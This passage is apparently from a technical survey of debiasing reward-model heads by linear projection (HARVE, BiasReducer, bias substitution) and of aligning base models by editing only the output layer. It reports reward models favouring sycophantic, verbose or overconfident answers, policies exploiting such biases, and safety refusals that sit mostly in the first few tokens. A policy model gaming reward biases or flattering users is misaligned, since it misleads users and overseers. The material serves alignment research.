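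Another remedy changes the projection instead of the pairs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, remove the unwanted direction with an oblique projection, chosen so that the representation keeps its covariance with the task label. They show that using an oblique projection instead of an orthogonal one makes no difference if a new head is then fitted without a penalty on large weights, but generally matters if the old head stays, as it does here. In the example, an oblique projection that protects the quality axis gives (0.8, −0.6). This restores the full weight on quality, but the penalty on length grows in proportion, so the two-coordinate model ranks responses exactly as it did with (0.224, −0.168).

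### How strong the projection should be

The choice of α had a large effect when Fein and colleagues tried to improve calibration. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should prefer high confidence on questions it answers correctly and low confidence on the rest. The table gives the rank correlation between preferred confidence and correctness after removing one direction for each confidence level.

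| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full projection more than doubled the calibration of Skywork-Qwen-8B but reduced that of Skywork-Llama-8B by almost two thirds. The two Llama-based models started out better calibrated, so their confidence directions probably contained useful information about whether an answer was right. Projection at half strength helped AllenAI-Llama-8B and made no measurable difference to Skywork-Llama-8B. At α = 1.5, which reverses the original preference along each direction, calibration almost disappeared in all four recent models. A developer would have to choose α separately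 for each model, using questions not used in the final test.

### Agreement with users

The sycophancy test added a user's suggested answer to questions that the reward model could answer correctly without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the models agreed with it in between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scores almost 80% on RewardBench2, agreed in 58% of cases. When the suggestion was right, agreement ranged from 60% for DeBERTa to 99.6% for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

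They then projected out the difference between agreeing and disagreeing responses. The table shows how often each model adopted a wrong suggestion on questions it could answer, and how often it adopted a right suggestion on questions it could not answer. Each figure is a simple average over four test sets.

| Reward model | Adopts a wrong suggestion, before → after | Adopts a right suggestion, before → after |
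|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |

On average, the edit reduced harmful agreement by about 6 points and helpful agreement by about 24 points. Helpful agreement fell in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test set, and in the other two harmful agreement rose slightly. The worst result was for AllenAI-Llama-8B on maths questions, where the model adopted 27.6% of right suggestions after the edit, down from 96.3%, and 88.7% of wrong ones, up from 75.6%.

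As in the worked example on sycophancy, either the chosen direction mixes agreement with correctness or h lacks the product of the two. Among responses that agree with the user, this product is whether the user is right, so a linear classifier trained on h to separate helpful from harmful agreement tests whether h contains the product.

Fein and colleagues trained such classifiers and measured their AUC, the probability of ranking a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.61 for four models and 0.77 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, which was also the least sycophantic. This suggests that the information is missing or faint in most of the models, in which case a better direction would not help. The evidence is not conclusive because the classifier has to compare responses to different questions, while a reward head only has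 to rank responses to the same question. Fitting a new head to pairs in which users are sometimes right and sometimes wrong would be a more direct test.

Earlier layers may hold a more usable signal of sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on representations from inside a reward model and subtracted a multiple of its output from the reward. They labeled agreement with a correct user as not sycophantic in the training data. A probe at layer 16, in the middle of the network, classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

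They then used the penalized reward to pick the best of up to 32 comments on a poem. The chosen comments depended less on whether the user claimed to like the poem. The probe reads a different layer, so this is not a final-layer edit. Poems also have no right answer, so the test does not show whether the penalty discourages agreeing with users who are right. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) looks for a similar signal inside chat models.

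### Low- and high-complexity biases

Fein and colleagues divide reward-model biases by how they respond to this edit. Removing a few directions can largely correct low-complexity biases (length, hedging and position). High-complexity biases (sycophancy and sensitivity to model-specific style) depend on context and overlap with signals the reward model needs.

Style here means how much a response reads like the writing of one language model, measured as the response's probability per byte under that model minus the median for nine others. Across 4,800 responses, the correlations between this measure and reward were weak, with an average size of about 0.1. But all five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. A policy that writes in a favoured style may therefore earn higher rewards without giving better answers.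 But text typical of one model may also be better, so some of the correlation may not be bias.

An independent test of the division used iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier to separate two groups, projects out the direction it uses, and trains another classifier on what is left. If a single direction carries the distinction, the second classifier should do little better than chance.

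| Distinction | AUC of first classifier | AUC after removing its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Long or short | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged or direct | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position of the answer | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Harmful or helpful agreement | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

The results for length and hedging fit the account well, except in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where length remained readable at 0.77. The results for style do not clearly support calling style complex. Removing one direction lowered style from 0.85 to 0.53 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, which looks much like the result for position bias in the same model. The agreement row also measures something different from the other rows, because it compares two kinds of agreement, while the sycophancy edit removed the difference between agreement and disagreement.

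Removing a single direction is always enough to equalize the averages of two groups, which hides the distinction from linear classifiers on the data used to find that direction. The practical difference between the two classes of bias is what else the edit removes and whether its effect carries over to new data. By that standard, there is a strong case for calling sycophancy complex, because the edit did more harm than good. The paper does not report trying projection on style.

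### Changing the representation instead

When the bias and the useful signal overlap in h, methods that act earlier in the network are better able to separate them. *SteerRM* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method finds the features that respond to formatting, which are concentrated in early layers, and suppresses them as the reward model runs. This raised the accuracy of six reward models, without retraining them, by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of a benchmark that pits content against presentation.

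Other methods retrain the reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to predict the bias from the reward model's final representations, and trains the reward model to make that prediction fail. The second network can detect nonlinear traces of the bias that removing a single direction would leave behind. The paper reports improvements for length, formatting and sycophancy.

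Fixing a bias usually requires knowing about it, because nobody can write contrast pairs for a preference they have not noticed. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* uses a language model to propose and refine candidate biases. It reports that a leading Skywork model often mistakenly favours responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) learns a representation that leaves out a named bias and trains the reward model on that representation. The paper also proves that differences between human raters can reveal the unbiased part even if nobody has named the bias, provided that no bias is common to all the raters and several other assumptions hold. Its experiments cover only named biases.

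## Editing several reward-model biases and training on the result

A reward model usually has several biases, and removing one direction from its head leaves the other biases in place. Two methods from 2026 edit the head to correct several biases together. *HARVE* uses pairs of responses that the reward model ranked wrongly. *BiasReducer* uses a list of named biases, such as length and sycophancy, and chooses which to correct for each new set of prompts. But better rankings do not guarantee a better policy, because a policy that can no longer earn reward by padding its answers may learn another way to earn it.

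### Editing against known failures

*HARVE* introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of responses, one good and one flawed. Of these, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and a language model then added one flaw to each good answer while keeping its length and structure. The flaws include invented court cases, missing parts of a legal test, and conclusions with hedges such as "likely" removed. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark of fluent answers that contain errors or answer the wrong question.

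In tests of eight open reward models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion weights, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, but each did poorly on some kinds of pairs. For example, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored a properly qualified legal answer above an overconfident version only 21% of the time.

For each reward model, the method takes the three or four legal flaws that the model handles worst, with about 20 training pairs for each. It keeps only the fooled pairs, in which the flawed answer scored higher, and averages the difference between the representations of the flawed and good answers. Scaled to length 1, this average is the direction v_k for flaw k. The directions overlap, so subtracting them separately would remove the shared part more than once. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, replaces them with perpendicular directions that span the same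 subspace. If these are the columns of U, the new head is

w′ = w − αUUᵀw

With a single direction, this is the projection Fein and colleagues used. It requires only the representations of a few dozen pairs and no gradient training.

Every v_k lies in the subspace, so w′·v_k = (1 − α)(w·v_k). The product w·v_k is proportional to the average margin by which flawed answers outscore good ones in the fooled pairs. At α = 1 that average margin is zero, so the flawed answer can still score higher in many of the pairs. At α = 1.25 the good answers score higher on average, by a quarter of the old margin. This is probably why the researchers chose strengths above 1 for all eight models, ranging from 1.1 to 2.5.

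Restricting the calculation to fooled pairs raises the average cosine between w and the direction from −0.05 to 0.24. The paper takes this as evidence that fooled pairs better isolate what the model wrongly rewards. Some of the rise is automatic, because w·(h_flawed − h_good) is positive for every fooled pair by definition. The filter is still useful because it avoids directions where w·v_k is negative. In those cases, the model already scores the good answers higher on average, and projection would weaken a correct preference. However, the filter leaves only about nine pairs per flaw, and only three for four of the flaws.

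### Comparison with fine-tuning

The researchers compared the edit with fine-tuning on the same 157 benchmark pairs mixed with general preference data. The table gives averages over the eight models for the better of two mixtures. RM-Bench covers chat, code, maths and safety, and in its hard part the better response is always the plainer one.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited head |
|---|---|---|---|
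| Targeted flaws | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other flaws | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard part | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

(These averages come from the paper's full results. Its text gives smaller gains for the edit, 21.1 points on targeted flaws and 2.4 on RM-Bench. It also says that the other flaws improved for every model, but three models got slightly worse.)

The edit did best on the targeted flaws for all eight models, while fine-tuning did slightly better on the other flaws. But the fine-tuning used only 942 pairs and about 180 updates, and it left the head frozen. It raised the largest model's accuracy on the targeted flaws by only 2 points, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. Fitting the head by gradient descent on the same pairs would have been a closer comparison to the edit.

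The RM-Bench gain is also not fully independent evidence, because the researchers watched RM-Bench scores while choosing α. Accuracy also fell in some areas despite the average gain. For GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 32% to 64% on chat but fell from 36% to 29% on maths.

In another experiment, the researchers split each direction into a style part, which they estimated by comparing long and short good answers, and a remainder specific to the flaw. Accuracy on the targeted flaws fell by 0.8 points when they removed only the style part, rose by 5.3 when they removed only the remainder, and rose by 16.7 when they removed both parts. They conclude that reward hacking comes from directions that interact.

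A linear head can produce this pattern without any interaction, because an edit corrects a pair only if it reverses the ranking. Suppose a flawed answer leads by 1.4, with 0.6 coming from style and 0.8 from the flaw. Removing either part alone leaves the flawed answer ahead, and only removing both eliminates its lead.

Average accuracy in the benchmark's sycophantic hacking category rose from 77% to 90%. However, this category includes flaws such as removing qualifications and adding needless disclaimers. The flaw closest to ordinary sycophancy is reasoning distorted to favour the outcome the user wants, and the researchers targeted it in only two of the eight models.

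### Giving each habit a coordinate

*BiasReducer* covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. To find them in the representation, it trains a sparse autoencoder on about 54,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The encoder turns the difference u between the two representations into a list of 128 to 256 coordinates,

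z = W_enc u + b_enc

and keeps the half with the largest absolute values. The decoder then tries to reconstruct u from them.

This sparse autoencoder reserves a coordinate z_a for each attribute a, whereas an ordinary one does not determine which coordinate stands for which attribute. It trains each reserved coordinate with two kinds of evidence, except the one for hedging, which has only the first kind. First, the length coordinate, for example, should follow differences in word count more closely than any other coordinate does. Second, it should rise when a rewrite lengthens a response and fall when a rewrite shortens one. Another coordinate absorbs changes that all the rewrites share, so that the attribute coordinates do not pick up effects of the rewriting process itself.

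The coordinates are only moderately good measures of the habits they are named after. On held-out pairs, the correlation between a coordinate and its measurement averaged 0.55. An autoencoder without this supervision reached 0.26, even with its best-matching coordinate for each attribute.

### From a coordinate to an edit

The next step finds the direction in which the representation varies along with the coordinate. It is the covariance between the two across ordinary responses:

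C_a = Cov(h, z_a)

The edited head is

w_a(λ) = w − λ (w·C_a)/(C_a·C_a) C_a

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is again a projection, with strength λ and the direction C_a scaled to length 1. Because the score is linear in h, its covariance with the coordinate is w·C_a. At λ = 1 the new weights are perpendicular to C_a, so the edited score no longer correlates with the coordinate.

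If z_a took only two values, C_a would point along the difference between the average representations of the two groups, as in the method of Fein and colleagues. But C_a comes from ordinary responses instead of matched pairs, so it is more likely to also reflect differences in response quality.

Another candidate is the direction the decoder uses to reconstruct the coordinate. When the researchers corrected one attribute at a time, covariance directions raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on three benchmarks, while decoder directions raised it by only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6.

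Suppose, for example, that two features both rise with length, so their covariance with length is C = (1, 1), and the head uses only the second, so w = (0, 1). If the decoder direction is (1, 0), it is perpendicular to w, so removing it leaves w unchanged and the score still depends on length. Removing the covariance direction instead changes w to (−0.5, 0.5). The new score depends on the difference between the features, which does not vary with length.

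The method tries twelve values of λ from 0.125 to 2 and selects the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points. Because the change in score is proportional to λ, this is the largest value within the accuracy limit. Choosing λ separately for each attribute gave the gains of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, compared with 7.7, 12.6 and 4.1 points when every λ was set to 1.

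### Choosing edits without preference labels

The edits are now ready for reuse, and the remaining task is to decide which of them a new dataset needs. For each attribute, the method computes two quantities from the new responses:

G_a = |Cov(w·h, z_a)|

I_a = average of |h·w_a(λ) − h·w|

G_a measures how strongly the original score depends on the attribute, and I_a measures how much the prepared edit would change the scores. The method ranks the attributes by each quantity and adds the two ranks. One version applies only the top-ranked edit. The other, BiasReducer-M, applies up to four in turn, reducing their strengths as needed to keep the total loss within 2 points.

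For one reward model, the method selected strong length and formatting edits on a benchmark of long, heavily formatted responses, but ranked sycophancy first on RM-Bench. A sample of 100 response pairs gave the same top choice as the full dataset 89% of the time.

The method does not require knowing which response in a pair is better. This makes it easy to apply, but it also means it cannot distinguish a justified dependence from a bias. If longer answers really are better in some dataset, scores will depend strongly on length, and the method will prioritize the length edit.

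### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers compared BiasReducer-M with two ways of retraining the reward model. One, based on an earlier method called RRM, builds extra preference pairs from the existing data. The other trains on the rewrites that defined the attributes. The table gives average accuracy over five reward models.

| Benchmark | Original | RRM | Trained on rewrites | BiasReducer-M | Gain over original |
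|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard part | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 60.8% | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 50.8% | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.9% | 6.9 |

BiasReducer-M beat both baselines in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. RRM beat it in the other two, both on JudgeBiasBench, by 1.6 and 3.7 points. BiasReducer-M had an advantage because its edits could be chosen using each benchmark's responses, though not their labels.

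Arena-StyleConflict, the benchmark with the largest gain, is also the least demanding test of whether an edit goes too far. It contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, so a model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. RM-Bench's hard part is similarly one-sided. The main protection against overcorrection is the 2-point limit on accuracy loss on ordinary preference pairs, which is larger than the losses Fein and colleagues found for most of their edits.

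### Training a policy on the edited scores

*BiasReducer* goes further than most work on reward-model editing by training policies with the edited model. It uses one reward model, Mistral-7B, to train two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, each once with the original head and once with the head edited by BiasReducer-M. The training method is GRPO, in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt and shifts towards those that score above the group's average.

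After 80 rounds, another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged responses to 100 new prompts. It rated their quality from 1 to 10 and separately marked any it found needlessly verbose or sycophantic.

| Policy | Training | Quality | Share verbose | Share sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original head | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
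| Qwen3-4B | Edited head | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original head | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited head | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training on the original scores made both policies wordier and slightly more sycophantic. Training on the edited scores avoided most or all of this, and quality was as good or better. The edit also reduced verbosity when the reward model picked the best of up to 256 responses.

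The sycophancy counts are small. Qwen gave 4 sycophantic responses instead of 8, and Llama gave 3 instead of 11. The difference for Qwen could easily be chance. The combined difference, 7 against 19, is more convincing, but a single training run per condition can't show how much the results vary between runs.

It is also unclear whether the sycophancy edit caused the improvement. Applied alone, it lowered the same reward model's accuracy on all three benchmarks by 0.7 to 1.4 points. Other edits in the combination may have contributed more.

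These results do not necessarily contradict the finding that sycophancy is hard to fix by removing a single direction. That finding concerned a reward model's agreement with wrong answers to questions it could otherwise answer. The judge of the trained policies looked for unwarranted flattery, or agreement with a mistaken premise, in responses to general prompts. Many of these prompts contain no claim that could be wrong, and flattery may be much easier to detect from wording alone than agreement with a wrong answer.

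The judge also flagged only unwarranted agreement, so a policy that agreed less with everyone, including users who were right, would look less sycophantic. The policy test therefore shows that visible sycophancy fell, but not that the reward model can now detect when a user is right.

### When a length penalty causes overconfidence

*Reward Bias Substitution* studies what else changes when developers correct one bias. Biases tend to correlate with one another and with quality, so a policy that stops exploiting one may exploit another more. The paper calls this bias substitution.

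Its main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on the scores of a strong reward model, minus a penalty for length:

adjusted reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens)/100

The researchers did four training runs at each penalty, λ = 0, 4 and 8. The table compares the runs at λ = 0 (no penalty) and λ = 8.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
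| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy also became more confident, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell. Multiple-choice accuracy and a measure of sycophancy stayed the same. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused those changes.

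A length penalty plausibly adds to reward models' existing penalty on hedging, because expressing doubt takes words. But stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. Some of that lost accuracy may come from the policy having less room to work out an answer, which would be a harm caused by the length penalty but not a shift to another bias.

Length is also linked to sycophancy. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. Rewarding brevity could therefore encourage endorsement in such cases, although the training experiment did not find this effect.

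The length penalty subtracts one feature's contribution from the score. Editing the head is meant to do the same, so the same risk applies even though the penalty leaves the head unchanged.

### Identical scores, different outcomes

The paper classifies a correction's effect by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The comparison covers the change in true quality and whether the average level of any untargeted bias changed.

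| Change in true quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| None | No effective change | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A separate category covers corrections whose outcome depends on which data the developer used to estimate the bias.

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of prompts and responses, which the paper calls the audit distribution. The paper's central theorem is that no score computed from such a collection can always distinguish among success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true quality of every response is known.

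In the proof, each response has three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. True reward is quality alone. The reward model adds all three, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence plus quality. In the audit data the three features are uncorrelated. The proof then covers four starting policies with different correlations between length and the other features.

If a starting policy's features follow a normal distribution, training has a simple effect. Rewarding one unit of length raises the average of any other feature by its covariance with length, divided by β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Removing the reward for length reverses that effect. With β = 1 and all variances equal to 1, the four cases are:

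| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and audit data, so the audit scores are the same across rows. The outcomes differ because the audit data do not show which features occur together in the policy's responses.

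"Substitution" is slightly misleading here, because confidence falls in the third row. The definition counts any change in another bias, including a reduction. But if the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5 instead of 0.5, confidence rises while quality falls, and the proof still works.

The theorem shows that misleading cases exist, but not that they are common. It also assumes that the audit data differ from what the starting policy writes. A developer who audits the starting policy's own responses and knows β can predict the result of training by reweighting those responses. This prediction becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

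Tests that only compare rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores, even though doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving β.

### A test on what the policy writes

A companion theorem shows that measuring the responses of both trained policies is enough. The proof is short, because changes in the policies' average quality and biases are exactly what define the outcomes. In practice, the paper recommends:

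- training a policy on the corrected scores, or using them to pick the best of several responses, and measuring the quality of the result;
- tracking other biases in those responses, at least length, confidence and sycophancy;
- reporting how much the correction changes the overall scale of the scores;
- repeating the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.

Even a correction that passes its tests could have increased a bias that nobody measured. Comparing averages can also miss a change that makes some responses much worse and others better.

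The researchers surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to show that its mitigation succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. One of the five was the projection method of Fein and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the survey. Another twelve reported higher-quality policy outputs but did not track enough other biases, and the remaining thirteen did not measure how the quality of policy outputs changed. None of the works measured the confidence of the trained policy's responses.

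*HARVE* would not meet this standard either, because it tests only fixed pairs of responses and trains no policy. *BiasReducer* comes much closer. It measures quality, length, verbosity and sycophancy in the outputs of policies from two model families, and compares the results with those from training on the original reward. But it uses only one reward model, and it reports neither margins of error for these tests nor the change in the scale of the scores.

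The most important omission is how the edit affected overconfidence. The judge was told to mark claims that were more certain than the evidence allowed, but the paper does not report the results. Qwen's judged quality rose, but we can't tell whether its overconfidence did too. Llama's quality was unchanged, so the edit could have replaced wordiness with overconfidence at no net benefit.

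## Making a base language model safe through its output layer

Editing a reward model changes a language model only indirectly, through the scores used to train it. A developer can also directly edit the language model's head, the output layer that gives every token a score. Chen and colleagues tried this on base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, and measured how much of a chat model's behaviour they could add by changing only that layer.

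Developers normally turn a base model into a chat model by training it further on example dialogues and human preferences. This training, which researchers often call alignment, usually adjusts weights throughout the network.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that a much smaller change might be enough comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues' *LIMA* (2023). Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from its original training on text, and that alignment mostly teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. They trained a base model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 prompts with responses, three quarters of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. In 43% of comparisons on 300 new prompts, people rated its response as equal to or better than GPT-4's.

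The evidence on safety was much more limited. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

Zhou and colleagues also adjusted all the weights, so their small training set doesn't show that the change to the network was small or shallow. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis lacked a precise definition and proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on a task. When programs could use a pretrained model, a few kilobytes were enough for strong performance in mathematics, translation and following instructions.

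By this measure, a change to the output layer can be large. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and h has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-weight version, so ΔW has about 131 million entries. At two bytes each, they take up about 260 megabytes. The edit is shallow because it comes at the end of the network, but it can store a lot of detail.

### Copying a chat model's word choices

Chen and colleagues started with a base model and the chat model that its developer had made from it. They froze the base model and trained ΔW by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs:

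1. Give both models the same text, consisting of a question and the answer so far.
2. Compute the chat model's probabilities for the next token, P_a, and those of the base model with its edited output layer, P_b.
3. Adjust ΔW to reduce the difference between the two sets of probabilities, added up over all the positions in the training texts.

They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

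KL = Σ P_a(v) log(P_a(v)/P_b(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "I" and "Sure", and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.15. If the edit changes the base model's probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence falls to about 0.01.

Because the representations h are frozen, this is like fitting a classifier's head, with the chat model's probabilities as targets instead of correct labels. Gradient descent adds a multiple of h to a token's row of weights where the chat model gives that token more probability than the edited model does, and subtracts a multiple of h where the chat model gives it less. The problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck at a solution worse than the best one.

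Chen and colleagues chose distillation because ordinary training on outside examples could teach the model things the chat model doesn't know. But distillation needs a finished chat model to copy, so the experiment does not show that training only the output layer could align a model from scratch.

### Results on Llama 2

The test used four datasets: GSM8K (school maths problems), ToxiGen (prompts about toxic language), AdvBench (harmful requests) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For TruthfulQA, the table gives the share of answers that were both true and informative. The harmful-response rate is the share of responses that a GPT model gave the worst score on a five-point scale.

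| Model | Maths accuracy | Toxicity score | Harmful-response rate | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 0.037 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 7B, edited output layer | 0.140 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| 7B, chat | 0.230 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 13B, base | 0.066 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 13B, edited output layer | 0.226 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 13B, chat | 0.324 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The edited base models scored the same as the chat models on the two safety tests, and every AdvBench response got the best possible harmlessness score. On TruthfulQA, the edit gave 94% of the chat model's improvement for the 7B model and 67% for the 13B model. On maths, it gave 53% and 62% respectively.

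The pattern was similar in two other models. The edit lowered the harmful-response rate of Mistral-7B from 0.92 to 0.12, compared with 0.06 for the chat version, but gave only a quarter of the improvement in maths. In a Qwen model with three billion weights, it lowered the rate from 0.29 to zero and gave 38% of the improvement in maths.

The training and test questions were different but came from the same four datasets. For AdvBench, Chen and colleagues trained on 421 requests and tested on 100 others. For TruthfulQA, they trained on 717 questions and tested on 100 others. The results therefore show that the edit works on new questions of a familiar kind, but not how it would handle a kind of harmful request absent from training. With 100 test requests, a score of zero is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

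Prompting alone achieved much of the same safety. Urial, an existing method, puts a few examples of well-styled answers before the user's question and changes no weights. It reduced the 7B base model's harmful-response rate from 0.66 to 0.07 and its toxicity to zero. For Mistral-7B, Urial's harmful-response rate was 0.10, slightly better than the edited output layer's. Base models can evidently already refuse harmful requests, and they need little intervention to do so on these tests.

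However, the kind of examples matters. When Chen and colleagues trained the 7B base model on the LIMA data, its harmful-response rate rose to 0.84. Learning to answer in the style of an assistant may have made it more likely to answer harmful requests too.

The edit was much better than Urial at maths and TruthfulQA, but it had an unfair advantage because it was trained on the chat model's probabilities for thousands of similar questions. None of the four tests measures over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, although the maths and TruthfulQA results show that the edited models had not learned to refuse everything.

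### A bakery sum

One of the maths problems asks for the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 per dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The correct total is $694. The base model added the three prices and answered $203.

With the edited output layer, the model began "To find the total cost" and worked through the items one at a time. It correctly computed $204 for the donuts, $160 for the cupcakes and $330 for the cheesecakes, but then added them up to $894 instead of $694. The chat model followed almost the same steps and got the correct total.

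The frozen layers could already multiply 3 by 68, but the base model's answer never reached a step that required it until the opening words changed. The addition went wrong at a single token, where the chat model wrote a 6 and the edited model wrote an 8. An output layer can correctly score 6 above 8 at that token only if h indicates that the sum begins with a 6. Raising the score of 6 everywhere would cause errors in other sums.

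In a second problem, someone runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The edited model again set out its steps neatly but left out one of the threes, and answered 180 metres instead of 540. In a third problem, about how often an alarm rang, laying out the steps was enough to get the right answer. These are single examples, and Llama 2's chat models also got most maths problems wrong. Still, the examples illustrate why a better format improves maths scores but doesn't raise them to the chat model's level.

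### How the first words determine the rest

The edit has such large effects because changing the first word of an answer also changes every later h. Once the output layer replaces "##" (the start of a heading) with "To", the frozen layers continue the text as they learned to in pretraining.

Chen and colleagues compared the token probabilities of the base and chat models at each position in 100 test answers. The divergence was largest over roughly the first ten tokens, where the edited output layer brought it close to zero. The edit reduced the divergence less at later positions, where the differences depended more on the content of the answer.

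*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found the same concentration in safety training. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". The divergence between the chat and base models was also much higher over the first few tokens than later.

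They then started base models' answers with a refusal phrase and let the models continue. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

| Opening words | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

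Starting the base Llama model's responses with a five-word opening made it almost as safe on this test as the chat model, which gave no harmful responses. An output layer that reliably produces such openings after harmful requests would therefore give the base model most of the chat model's safety on this test.

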